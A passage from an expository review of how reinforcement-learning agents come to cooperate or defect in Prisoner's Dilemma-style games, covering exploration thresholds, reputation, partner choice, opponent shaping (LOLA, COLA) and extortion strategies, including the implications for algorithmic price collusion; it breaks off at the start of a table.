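Since the cycle depends on stale estimates, enough exploration should end it. The exact amount follows from asking when the two averages can be equal. Let ε be the exploration rate, the share of rounds in which an agent picks at random, and let *P* be the share of rounds in which it cooperates. An agent takes its less-preferred action with probability ε/2. It therefore defects against a cooperator in (ε/2)(1 − ε/2) of rounds, whether the pair currently prefers cooperating or defecting. The average rewards from the two actions are then equal when

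*P*(1 − *P*) = (ε/2)(1 − ε/2) × *b*/(*b* − *c*)

The left side can never exceed 1/4, while the right side grows with exploration. A solution that can attract the learners exists only if

ε < 1 − √(*c*/*b*)

Banchio and Mantegazza derived this threshold for their investment game, and Geng and colleagues prove it for any benefit and cost. In the running example it is 1 − √(1/3), or about 0.42. Geng's group call the resting point below the threshold a pseudo-equilibrium, because it lies on the boundary where the agents value both actions equally, and cooperation is not a best reply there. Their formula also gives the share of time for which the agents prefer cooperating:

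| Exploration rate | Share of time cooperation is preferred |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 92% |
| 0.3 | 85% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| Above 0.42 | No cooperative resting point |

Researchers usually set the exploration rate at 0.1 or lower, well inside the range where the cycle can persist. The range widens as the cost of cooperating falls relative to its benefit, because a smaller gain from defecting takes more exploration to detect. With *g* at 1.8 in the investment game, the cost is a ninth of the benefit, and the cycle can persist at exploration rates below 0.67.

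Mutual defection remains stable at every exploration rate, so below the threshold the agents' initial estimates determine whether they end up cooperating or defecting. Geng and colleagues find that when exploration is very rare, learners end up defecting only if they initially prefer defection and estimate the value of cooperating to be below the payoff for mutual defection. Optimistic learners end up cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza's simulated agents started with estimates higher than any possible payoff in the game, which favoured cooperation.

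These results assume very small learning steps and two agents with identical starting estimates. If the estimates differ even slightly, the motion becomes chaotic and no exact resting point exists. But Banchio and Mantegazza found that one such path spent over 90% of its time near the point where both agents value the two actions equally, so the coupling doesn't seem to depend on perfect symmetry.

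If the partner's policy stayed fixed at 92% cooperation, always defecting would earn about 3.77 per round and always cooperating about 2.77, although a researcher who saw only these agents' behaviour might conclude that cooperating earns more. Geng's group write that "defection remains the superior action" in such cases. Researchers can distinguish coupled cooperation from cooperation that is a strict best reply by freezing the partner's policy and trying defection, or by raising the exploration rate. Cooperation that is a strict best reply should survive a modest increase, while coupled cooperation disappears at the threshold.

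### Feedback about the road not taken

Exploration affects how fast an agent revises each estimate. While an agent prefers cooperating and explores in 10% of rounds, it revises its estimate for cooperating 19 times as often as its estimate for defecting. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a learner that revises all its estimates at the same speed learns the dominant strategy in any game where every player has one. This holds whatever learning methods the other players use, but if the strategy is only weakly dominant, the others must also keep trying all their actions. In games without dominant strategies, such learners still abandon actions that are strictly worse than another action if they explore rarely, and then abandon any that become strictly worse once those are gone.

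An agent could equalise the speeds by always acting at random, but then it would never use what it learns. A more practical method is to work out after each round what the other action would have earned against the same partner, and update both estimates. In the running example, defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so the gap between the two estimates moves steadily towards 1. With this method, both learners in the first table would have preferred defection after a single round.

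When the learners are competing sellers, cooperation means collusion against their customers, so defection benefits buyers. Banchio and Mantegazza describe two firms that each charge either 0.50 or 2. Each earns 1 if both charge the high price and 0.625 if both charge the low one, but a firm that undercuts its rival earns 1.25 and leaves it nothing. Firms that learn only from the price they charged can get stuck at the high price, while firms that also calculate the profit from the other price end up at the low one. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found the same contrast in simulations with a hundred possible prices.

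Coupling can also lead learners to divide a market. In another of Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, two advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs both advertisers learned not to bid on each other's brand names. This earned each of them 0.6 per round instead of 0.3.

An auction designer who has made honest bidding a dominant strategy therefore cannot assume that learning programs will bid honestly. The designer can fix this by telling each bidder enough to calculate what any other bid they could have made would have brought. Publishing all the bids would be enough, but it would reveal more than necessary and might help bidders collude in the ordinary way. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the sufficient feedback that reveals the least is a menu, sent after the auction, of the outcomes the bidder could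 have had given what the others bid. When a single item is for sale, the menu amounts to the lowest bid that would have won, which Google already reports in its display-advertising auctions.

The same theorem implies that if the agents' cooperation depends on coupling, giving them better information about their alternatives will stop them from cooperating.

### Does defection win in the end?

With learning steps of ordinary size, agents can leave the cooperative cycle by chance. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) studies the very long-run behavior of Q-learners without memory in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, price competition and some auctions. If the agents never explore, they can cooperate forever because neither tries anything else. If they keep exploring at a constant but very small rate, they spend almost all their time at the game's equilibrium,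 which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

The proof depends on an asymmetry that also appears in the first table. A series of experiments, each by one agent alone, can lead from cooperation to defection, but the state of mutual defection that survives in the long run withstands any single experiment. This doesn't contradict the cooperative pseudo-equilibrium, because the two results take different limits. Banchio and Mantegazza shrink the learning steps with exploration fixed, while Xu and Zhao shrink exploration with the steps fixed.

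Independent learners can take too long to reach equilibrium for it to matter in practice. Xu and Zhao find that the time required grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises. Exploring unprofitable actions keeps undoing the agents' progress, so their estimates wander almost at random. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from exploring such actions, the pair reached equilibrium in a manageable time. A simulation that ends in cooperation may therefore have stopped before the agents reached equilibrium, and the final rounds alone aren't enough to tell.

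The result also depends on how agents explore. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) reports a proof by Dolgopolov that defection is the only long-run outcome for agents that explore by choosing actions at random at a fixed rate. If they instead explore actions with higher estimated values more often, some cooperation can survive, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate.

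Conjeaud asks what happens when the agents' owners choose the exploration rates. An agent that explores more learns sooner that defecting earns more, and it exploits a partner that learns this more slowly. This tempts each owner to raise their agent's rate, and in simulations the owners chose higher rates than was good for them jointly. But Conjeaud proves that whenever neither owner can gain by changing only their own agent's rate, both earn more than they would from mutual defection. An owner can therefore profit from running a learner that misjudges its options, as long as the other owner's learner does too. The profit comes from the choice of learning method, since cooperating is still the worse action in each round.

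### Small batches and the escape from defection

Many learners collect a batch of rounds before they revise their estimates, and the average reward for each action determines how much they revise its estimate. Batch size affects learning in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt for different reasons.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, large batches should remove the coupling. An agent that explores in 10% of rounds and learns after every round updates its estimate of the less-preferred action in only 5% of rounds. With batches of 64 rounds, the agent tries that action at least once in about 96% of batches, so it updates both estimates at nearly the same rate. By the reasoning above, it should then learn to defect.

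In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the difficulty is getting out of mutual defection. Geng and colleagues simulated a Stag Hunt in which two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player gets 0. The agents began by preferring defection and explored in 10% of rounds. They moved to cooperation sooner with smaller batches, but stayed stuck in mutual defection with large ones.

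The reason is sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the batch size. An agent among defectors gets 1 for defecting. When it tries cooperating, it gets 4 if its partner happens to explore in the same round and 0 otherwise. In a small batch, one or two lucky trials can lift the average above 1 and make cooperating look better, while a large batch averages out this luck.

Chance can also carry agents from cooperation back to defection, but less easily in this game. For rare exploration and a batch size *B*, Geng and colleagues calculate that the rate of leaving either equilibrium falls roughly as exp(−*kB*/α). The constant *k* compares what the agents would lose by switching alone with how widely the rewards of the rarely tried action vary:

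- To leave defection, *k* is (1 − 0)²/(4 − 0)² = 1/16.
- To leave cooperation, *k* is (4 − 2)²/(2 − 1)² = 4.

Agents therefore leave defection far more often than they leave cooperation, and they spend most of their time cooperating. Larger batches slow the switch to cooperation, but they slow the return to defection even more.

Geng's group connect this with risk dominance. Cooperation is risk-dominant in their game because, against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect, it averages 2 while defection averages 1.5. They show that agents spend more time cooperating whenever cooperation is risk-dominant. But their formula implies that risk dominance is not required. In the Stag Hunt used earlier, where a lone defector gets 3, the two actions have equal averages against such a partner. Yet *k* is 1/16 for leaving defection and 1/4 for leaving cooperation, so cooperation has the advantage.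 The calculation assumes that the agent plays against a copy of its own current policy, and two agents with separate estimates may behave differently.

### Do deep learners behave the same way?

The learners so far store each estimate separately in a table. Deep learners compute their estimates with a neural network, and the evidence on whether coupling also occurs in them is indirect. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) reports similar behaviour in both kinds. Learners with tables cooperated more often when they explored less and took smaller learning steps, and never cooperated at an exploration rate of 0.2. A neural network also learned to cooperate when it played against itself and its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01. However, these learners observe the previous round, so they can answer defection with defection, and their cooperation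 need not come from stale estimates. Conjeaud also cites simulations by Hettich in which deep Q-learners reached high prices faster than table-based pricing algorithms that learn to punish undercutting.

The coupling may weaken in deep learners for two reasons. They usually learn from batches, which tend to contain both actions, and updating one action's estimate also shifts the other's because both come from the same network. But many deep learners draw their batches from a store of old rounds, which could keep estimates out of date in a new way.

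The coupling has less effect on methods that adjust the policy directly. In the actor-critic learners that Geng and colleagues analyse, one part estimates values and another changes the policy. If the estimates adjust to the partner's current behaviour before the policy changes much, the estimated value of defecting is always higher than that of cooperating by the full cost *c*, and the agents drift towards defecting.

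## When do repetition, reputation and a responsive environment make cooperation the best reply?

Learners without memory cannot respond to a defection, so in a one-shot dilemma they cooperate only while their estimates are out of date. If they can observe the previous round, an agent that defects now may lose its partner's cooperation later. Cooperation can then be the best reply to a partner who responds in the right way, depending largely on the discount factor. It is still not dominant, because the repeated game has no dominant strategy.

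### A test for stable policies

Geng and colleagues give a test that covers many such situations. It applies to a set of fixed policies, one per agent, that each prescribe one action for each possible observation. For each agent and observation, the test compares the total discounted reward from every available action, assuming that the agent returns to its policy in the next round and that the others follow theirs throughout. If the prescribed action earns strictly more than the alternatives in every case, the policies are stable. Q-learners whose estimates are close to these totals will then converge to the totals and keep the same policies. If a prescribed action ever earns strictly less than an alternative, learners cannot settle on those policies.

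Near such a point, small errors in the estimates don't change which action an agent prefers, so no agent's behaviour changes. Each learner then faces a stationary environment, where Q-learning converges. This proof assumes small learning steps, and the same test works for actor-critic learners.

To pass the test, a policy must prescribe the best action even after events that rarely happen. But the test compares actions against partners who follow the given policies, so passing it shows only that cooperation is a best reply to those partners.

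### Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift

Two agents play the running example repeatedly, and each observes what both did in the previous round. Only two cooperative policies of this kind pass the test when exploration is rare:

- Grim trigger cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else.
- Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round, and defects if they did different things.

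Suppose both agents have been cooperating and one considers defecting once. The table shows what it would earn.

| Agent's choice | This round | Next round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps cooperating | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defects once, both use grim trigger | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Defects once, both use win-stay, lose-shift | 4 | 1 | 3 |

An agent that defects against grim trigger gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. The discounted losses total 2γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 if γ is above 1/3. For any benefit *b* and cost *c*, cooperation is the best reply to grim trigger if γ > *c*/*b*.

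Under win-stay, lose-shift, the defection produces a mismatch, so both agents defect in the next round. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperating. The agent gains 1 point now and loses 2 points in the next round, so the loss outweighs the gain only if 2γ > 1. The general condition is γ > *c*/(*b* − *c*), or 1/2 in the running example. No discount factor is high enough if the benefit is at most twice the cost.

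Both policies must also prescribe the best action after a defection. After a mismatch, the partner will defect next whatever the agent does, so cooperating would lose the agent a point under either policy. It would bring no benefit under grim trigger, and under win-stay, lose-shift it would also delay the return to cooperation by creating another mismatch.

Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round, so it is a much weaker deterrent than grim trigger. With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting once cuts the agent's total from 30 to 13 under grim trigger, but only to 29.2 under win-stay, lose-shift.

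Exploration nevertheless favours the milder policy. One accidental defection ends cooperation between grim-trigger agents until both cooperate by accident in the same round. A very patient agent does better not to wait for that. If its partner cooperates by accident in 5% of rounds, the agent can give up 1 point per round by cooperating every time, and the partner's first accident will restore mutual cooperation. Grim trigger requires the agent to defect instead, so it is not the best reply. The formulas of Geng and colleagues imply that, when agents pick at random in 10% of rounds, grim trigger is stable in the running example only for discount factors between about 0.39 and 0.97.

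Win-stay, lose-shift has no such upper limit. At the same exploration rate, it needs a discount factor above 0.65. It fails at every discount factor once agents pick at random in more than about 23% of rounds, because the partner's response is then too unreliable to reward cooperation.

### Why tit for tat does not last

Tit for tat, the best-known way of returning cooperation, fails the test. Against a partner using it, cooperating loses the agent 1 point now and gains it 3 points in the next round, whatever has happened before. If the discount factor γ is above 1/3, cooperating is better even after the partner has defected, and if γ is below 1/3, defecting is better even after the partner has cooperated. No value of γ therefore makes it strictly best both to cooperate after cooperation and to defect after defection, as tit for tat requires.

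*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) points out that a patient learner that keeps facing tit for tat will come to cooperate unconditionally, because that earns it the most. Its partner then has no reason to cooperate, because an unconditional cooperator never retaliates. Two agents that always cooperate are not playing best replies to each other either, as each would gain 1 point per round by defecting.

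Tit for tat also did not last when Geng and colleagues let agents learn which strategy to use instead of which action to take. Each agent chose among 100 strategies that respond to the partner's last move, and cooperation had a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. The population moved from constant defection to tit for tat, then to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. After that it cycled between generous tit for tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout this cycle.

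### Folk theorems and the last round

Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift are two of many cooperative equilibria in the repeated game. The folk theorems of game theory show, roughly, that if players are patient enough, any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. Players follow the pattern because the others will punish them if they don't.

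In the running example, an agent can always secure 1 point per round by defecting, so an equilibrium only has to give each agent an average above 1. One agent might cooperate in every round while the other defects in every second round, which gives them averages of 1.5 and 3.5 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is an equilibrium if any departure leads to permanent mutual defection, because even the exploited agent does better by continuing. Repetition therefore makes fair cooperation possible without favouring it over exploitation or constant defection.

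All of this depends on the game having no known last round. If agents can see which round it is, they learn to defect in the last one because no later reward depends on it. Once they do, nothing an agent does in the second-to-last round affects its partner's next move, so defecting is better there too. The same logic, called backward induction, extends defection back to the first round. Learners can reach this outcome by trial and error, one round at a time, without being sure of each other's reasoning.

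An uncertain ending avoids the problem. If the game continues after each round with a fixed probability, that probability acts as a discount factor on future rewards. The thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 then correspond to games that last 1.5 and 2 rounds on average. A learner that cannot observe the round number is in a similar position even if the game's length is fixed, because it has no separate estimate for the last round.

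### Reputation

In a large population an agent may never meet the same partner twice, so the partner it exploits cannot punish it. Other agents can punish it if they know what it did. In the reputation model of Geng and colleagues, every agent has a good or bad label. An agent sees its partner's label with probability *q* and otherwise assumes the partner is good. Under the simplest rule, image scoring, an agent gets a good label for cooperating and a bad one for defecting.

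Suppose everyone cooperates with partners who seem good and defects against the rest. An agent that defects against a good partner saves *c* now. In its next encounter, the new partner sees the bad label with probability *q* and withholds *b*. The agent can then restore its label by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore the better choice if

γ*q* > *c*/*b*

In the running example, γ*q* must exceed 1/3. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 will cooperate if partners see its label more than 37% of the time. If they see it only half the time, the discount factor must be above 2/3.

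This result covers only how agents treat good partners, because the model forces them to defect against bad ones. If they could choose, they would have the same problem as with tit for tat. Defecting saves *c* and earns a bad label whether the partner is good or bad, so whenever agents do better by cooperating with good partners, they also do better by cooperating with bad ones, and nobody would punish defectors.

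More detailed rules solve this by treating defection against a bad partner as justified, so a good agent that does it stays good. Researchers have identified eight combinations of rule and strategy that work this way, called the leading eight. Geng and colleagues find that all eight are stable without any forced actions if agents can almost always see reputations and γ > *c*/*b*. In their simulations, agents that started by always defecting learned each of the eight strategies.

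Reputation is more fragile if a few agents do not respond to incentives. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) study an infinite population of very patient agents, each of whom sees a few of its partner's past actions. A small fraction of the agents follow fixed behaviour regardless of their payoffs. A partner's record then helps predict what it will do, since an agent with many past defections is more likely to defect again.

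What follows depends on when defecting gains more:

- If it gains more against a cooperator, agents have the strongest reason to defect against partners with clean records. A constant defector is then more likely to meet cooperation than a cooperator is, so cooperation collapses.
- If it gains more against a defector, cooperation can survive when agents see at least two past actions. They cooperate with partners who have no recorded defections, defect against those with two or more, and sometimes defect against those with one.

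In the running example, defecting gains exactly 1 in both cases. This is the borderline that neither result covers.

Agents may also learn what the partner's earlier opponents did. Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can then survive if a lone defector gains less than half of what its partner loses. The running example meets this condition, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 3. The same condition applies when agents can see only that someone defected in an earlier encounter, not who. One defection then gives both players a bad record. If deterring defection requires future partners to punish a bad record more than half the time, each defection leads to more than one new defection, and defection spreads through the population.

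The most effective record shows only how an agent treated partners who cooperated. With it, cooperation can be an equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma. The record doesn't include punishment of defectors, so punishing them can't harm an agent's reputation. The leading eight protect punishers in a similar way.

### Choosing partners

Agents can avoid a partner with a bad record instead of defecting against it. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of neural-network Q-learners on the same payoffs as the running example. In each round, every agent saw the last action of every other agent and picked a partner, which could not refuse. Agents that were picked often therefore played more games and had more chances to earn.

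With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect and never recovered. With partner choice they went through four phases:

1. They defected, because they had not yet learned to choose well.
2. From about 2,500 episodes, they picked partners who had cooperated and exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, more agents began to retaliate, and exploitation fell.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most encounters ended in mutual cooperation, and most agents behaved much like tit for tat.

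During the third phase, the agents that always cooperated earned the most. A retaliating agent lost its clean record whenever it punished a defector, so others picked it less often, while unconditional cooperators benefited from the punishment and kept their own records clean. Image scoring has the same weakness. The payoffs alone don't explain why so many agents kept retaliating, but Anastassacos and colleagues argue that the cooperative society depended on the retaliators, because without them unconditional cooperators would be easy to exploit.

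More information about partners does not always increase cooperation. In a similar experiment with 32 agents, Son and colleagues told each agent its opponent's identity as well as its last action. Mutual cooperation fell below 30% of encounters, far less than when opponents were anonymous. A defector could learn to exploit one victim, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against many agents. When agents could see the last five or ten actions, identifying opponents no longer made a significant difference.

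Son and colleagues also paired agents at random with their neighbours in a network. Mutual defection was more common in networks where agents had more neighbours or where fewer steps separated any two agents. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same one twice in a row, so a partner is less likely to retaliate soon. They compare this effect to a lower discount factor. They suggest that, among networks with the same number of neighbours per agent, shorter paths let defection spread faster.

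### An environment that responds

Agents that know nothing about each other can also have a reason to cooperate if their actions change the environment. Geng and colleagues analyse a game with a productive state and a degraded one, in which agents observe only the current state. Cooperating costs *c* in either state, and it gives the partner *b*<sub>A</sub> in the productive state but only *b*<sub>B</sub> in the degraded one. Mutual cooperation leads to the productive state in the next round, and any defection leads to the degraded one.

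Let the cost be 1 and the benefits 5 and 2, and suppose both agents cooperate in both states. An agent that defects saves 1 point now. In the next round it receives 2 from its partner instead of 5, after which the environment is productive again. Cooperation is the better choice if 3γ > 1, and the general condition is

γ > *c*/(*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>)

The calculation is the same in the degraded state, where an agent cooperates to restore the environment. Unconditional cooperation is therefore stable here, although it never is in the ordinary repeated game. Neither agent has to punish the other, because defection degrades the environment and so lowers the defector's own future payoffs.

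The condition implies that agents have little reason to protect an environment that defection barely degrades. If degradation reduced the benefit only from 5 to 4, the difference would equal the cost, and no discount factor below 1 would be high enough to make cooperation the best reply.

Agents can also cooperate while the environment is productive and stop cooperating once it degrades. This policy resembles grim trigger. It needs less patience (γ above *c*/*b*<sub>A</sub>, which is 1/5 in the example), but it is just as sensitive to accidental defections.

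### Larger groups

With more than two agents, each has less influence on what happens next. In the group version, each of *k* members decides whether to contribute *c* to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of *r*<sub>A</sub> in the productive state or *r*<sub>B</sub> in the degraded state, and the members share it equally. Both factors are smaller than *k*, so an agent's immediate return from contributing is always less than *c*. The chance that a productive environment degrades equals the share of members who defect, and a degraded one can recover only through a round in which everyone contributes.

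Geng and colleagues find that contributing in both states is stable if and only if

*k* < *r*<sub>A</sub> + γ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), provided that γ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) ≥ 1

Suppose *c* is 1, the factors are 2.8 and 1.2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The side condition holds, because 0.9 × (2.8 − 1.2) = 1.44. The limit is 2.8 + 1.44 = 4.24, so groups of four can sustain cooperation but groups of five cannot.

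| Group size | Saved by not contributing | Expected loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 − 2.8/4 = 0.30 | 1.44/4 = 0.36 |
| 5 | 1 − 2.8/5 = 0.44 | 1.44/5 ≈ 0.29 |

Defection is more tempting in a larger group because an agent gets back less of its own contribution and its defection is less likely to degrade the environment.

The side condition concerns the degraded state. There a single defector is certain to prevent recovery, which costs it 1.44 in the next round. This is more than its whole contribution, so it will help to restore the environment however large the group is. Less patient agents may not. With a discount factor of 0.3, the main limit is 3.28, which would seem to allow groups of three. But a member of a degraded group of three saves 1 − 1.2/3 = 0.6 by defecting and loses only 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, so the group never recovers. (If the side condition fails, cooperation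 can still be stable, but the group must be small enough to meet a second limit as well.)

Greater patience does not make cooperation sustainable in a large group that restores its environment. Even as the discount factor approaches 1, the limit on group size in this example rises only to 4.4. Agents that stop contributing once the environment degrades can sustain cooperation in groups of up to 18 with a discount factor of 0.9, because the punishment for a collapse is permanent. This works only if accidental defections are very rare, since a single one can end cooperation for everyone.

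### From constant defection to cooperation

Even when a cooperative policy is stable, learners may never find it, because constant defection is also stable in the repeated game, in the responsive environment when exploration is rare, and in the public goods groups. Geng and colleagues nevertheless saw simulated agents that initially preferred defection move to win-stay, lose-shift. They attribute this to chance variation in the batches of experience the agents learned from.

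*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that such a move can happen without luck. In its simplest result the agents never explore, and both use the same table of estimates, so they always have the same policy. They start by defecting after every outcome. The discount factor must be above 1/2 in the running example, the same threshold that makes win-stay, lose-shift stable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agents go through three stages:

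1. Both defect, and their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 10, the value of 1 point per round for ever. Once it drops below their estimate for cooperating, both cooperate instead.
2. They now follow a policy called lose-shift, which cooperates after mutual defection and defects after anything else. They therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 19.5, the value of earning 1 and 3 in turn.
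3. Once that estimate drops below the one for cooperating, they keep cooperating. They have reached win-stay, lose-shift, and their estimate for cooperating rises towards 30.

This works only if the starting estimates are optimistic within certain limits. The estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be above 10, the value of constant defection, but below 19.5. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must be between 19.5 and 30, and higher than the estimate for defecting after mutual defection. At each observation, the estimate for defecting must still start higher than the estimate for cooperating, because the agents begin as defectors. In simulations that broke any one of the theorem's conditions, the agents failed to reach win-stay, lose-shift.

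Training the agent first against a partner who acts at random is a practical way to get roughly suitable values. In the running example, this would give values of 25 for defecting and 24 for cooperating after every outcome. The agent prefers defection but expects far more than mutual defection will yield, because its random partner cooperated half the time. These values don't fully meet the theorem's conditions, because 24 is above the limit of 19.5 for cooperating after mutual defection.

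The guarantee is weaker when the agents explore. If the exploration rate and the learning steps are small enough, the agents reach either the lose-shift policy or the win-stay, lose-shift policy with high probability. Two agents using lose-shift cooperate only every second round, and their policy is not stable, so the theorem does not guarantee that cooperation will last.

The proof also depends on the shared table. When the agents first try cooperating after mutual defection, both switch in the same round and get 3. An agent that switched alone would get 0, and its estimate for cooperating would fall. In simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, learners with separate tables moved between several strategies but played win-stay, lose-shift most of the time. This is encouraging, but there is no comparable proof for separate tables.

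The researchers' neural network also learned to cooperate in self-play. It first played 500 rounds against a random partner, and when self-play began it defected after every outcome. It learned to cooperate first after being exploited, then after mutual defection and finally after mutual cooperation. At around 6,000 rounds it went back to defecting after being exploited, which completed win-stay, lose-shift. The order differs from the one in the theorem, but the final policy is the same.

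### When cooperation harms outsiders

Cooperation between competing sellers harms their customers, and many sellers let software set their prices. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an estimate that a third of Amazon's largest outside sellers did so by 2015. It also describes simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which Q-learners learned to keep prices high by rewarding and punishing each other, without being instructed to collude.

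Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, where pricing software that uses machine learning spread after 2017. Adopting it raised profit margins only where several competitors used it. This result would be expected if the programs had learned to avoid undercutting each other, since a program that was just better at setting prices should also have helped a station whose rivals didn't use one. But we can't tell from margins alone whether the programs retaliate against price cuts or have failed to learn that undercutting pays.

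Regulators may therefore need different remedies for the two kinds of collusion. Better information about the profit from a lower price should end collusion that depends on stale estimates, but not collusion between sellers that correctly expect retaliation. In that case, weakening the retaliation would help buyers more, for example by making it harder for sellers to observe a rival's price cut or by slowing their response.

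## Can agents that influence one another's learning reach cooperation?

Grim trigger and similar policies make cooperation the best reply by punishing a defection within the game. A partner that is still learning can also respond by changing its policy. Exploiting such a partner teaches it to defect, which reduces what the agent earns from it later, while rewarding cooperation teaches it to cooperate. Independent learners ignore this effect, but an agent that uses opponent shaping acts partly to change what its partner learns.

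### Teaching a partner to cooperate

Suppose agents A and B play the running example many times. B cooperates with probability *q* in every round. A cooperates with probability *r* if B cooperated in the previous round, and never if B defected. Each agent gets 3 points whenever its partner cooperates and 1 point whenever it defects itself, so their average payoffs are:

- A earns 1 + (3 − *r*)*q*.
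- B earns 1 + (3*r* − 1)*q*.

B does better by cooperating more if *r* is above 1/3. But A gives up 1 point each time it returns B's cooperation, so if A is an independent learner, it lowers *r*. Once *r* is below 1/3, B learns to defect.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of opponent shaping, known as LOLA. A LOLA agent does not maximise its payoff against the partner's current policy. It maximises the payoff it expects after the partner has taken one ordinary learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ for the payoffs. The agent changes its policy by

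Δθ₁ = δ [ ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + η × ∂*V*₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ ]

The first term in the brackets is ordinary learning. The second multiplies what the agent would gain from a change in its partner's policy by the agent's influence on the direction in which the partner learns. The agent's learning rate is δ, and η is the learning rate it assumes for its partner.

In the example, the three derivatives are −*q*, 3 − *r* and 3. If *r* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.5, the ordinary term is −0.5, so an independent learner would return less cooperation. With η at 0.1, the shaping term is 0.1 × 2.8 × 3 = 0.84. The two terms sum to 0.34, so a LOLA agent returns more cooperation.

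A still aims to raise its own payoff. If both agents keep these settings and learn in very small steps, they settle where A reciprocates one in three of B's cooperative moves and B cooperates in 80% of rounds. A then earns about 3.1 per round, and B earns 1, no more than it would from mutual defection.

### LOLA against itself and others

Foerster's group tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0.96, where each agent remembered only the previous round. Independent learners nearly always ended in mutual defection. When both agents used LOLA, 81% of the policies they learned were consistent with tit for tat. The table gives the agent's average payoff per round, with 3 added to the original figures so that mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection pays 1. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

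| Agent's learning rule | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA | Partner uses second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1.01 | 1.46 | 1.54 |
| LOLA | 1.72 | 1.96 | 1.86 |

LOLA earns more in every column of the table, and Foerster and colleagues call it dominant over independent learning in this game. Their claim is about the choice among the learning rules in the table. Cooperation in the game itself is not dominant, since a LOLA agent cooperates only because its partner's learning responds to its actions. Foerster and colleagues leave open whether a method outside this family of learning rules could exploit LOLA.

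LOLA also needs information that agents rarely have. The basic version assumes that an agent can see its partner's policy parameters and payoffs. Foerster's group removed access to the parameters in the Coin Game, where two agents, each assigned a colour, collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes and loses 2 points when its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. With full access, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour. When they had to infer the partner's policy from its behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that take every coin. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA relies on noisy estimates and accounts only for the immediate effect on the partner's learning.

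### When both agents expect the other to give way

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) studies the consequences in several games, including Tandem. In Tandem, each agent chooses an amount and gains 2 points per unit of its own amount, but loses points equal to the square of the two amounts' sum. Independent learners stop when the sum reaches 1, where their combined score is zero.

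A LOLA agent expects its partner to cut back if it raises its own amount, so it raises that amount further. Both agents do this, and neither cuts back as the other expected. If each assumes a learning rate of 0.1 for its partner, the sum of their amounts settles at about 1.31, and together they lose 0.82 points.

Researchers call this behaviour arrogant and had suspected that the false assumption caused it. Willi's group removed the assumption by training neural networks to produce a pair of learning rules, each of which correctly anticipates the other's next step. The agents still failed to stay at the stable outcome in Tandem, so a false assumption about the partner cannot be the only cause of the arrogance.

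The assumed learning rate also affects the outcome in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When it was low, every method that Willi and colleagues tested led to mutual defection. When it was high, the agents with consistent rules came close to the best total payoff.

### Extortion

A's behaviour in the first example is close to what game theorists call extortion. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a player who remembers only one round can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs. A player using an extortionate strategy gains a fixed multiple of what the partner gains, with both gains measured relative to mutual defection. The partner cannot change this multiple, even with a longer memory.

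With the running example's payoffs, A enforces a ratio of 3 by setting *r* to 0.6. Each time B cooperates, B gives up 1 point and gets back 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, a net gain of 0.8. A receives 3 points and gives up 0.6, a net gain of 2.4. The next table shows what happens if B always cooperates.

| Share of cooperation A returns | A earns | B earns | Ratio of gains over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
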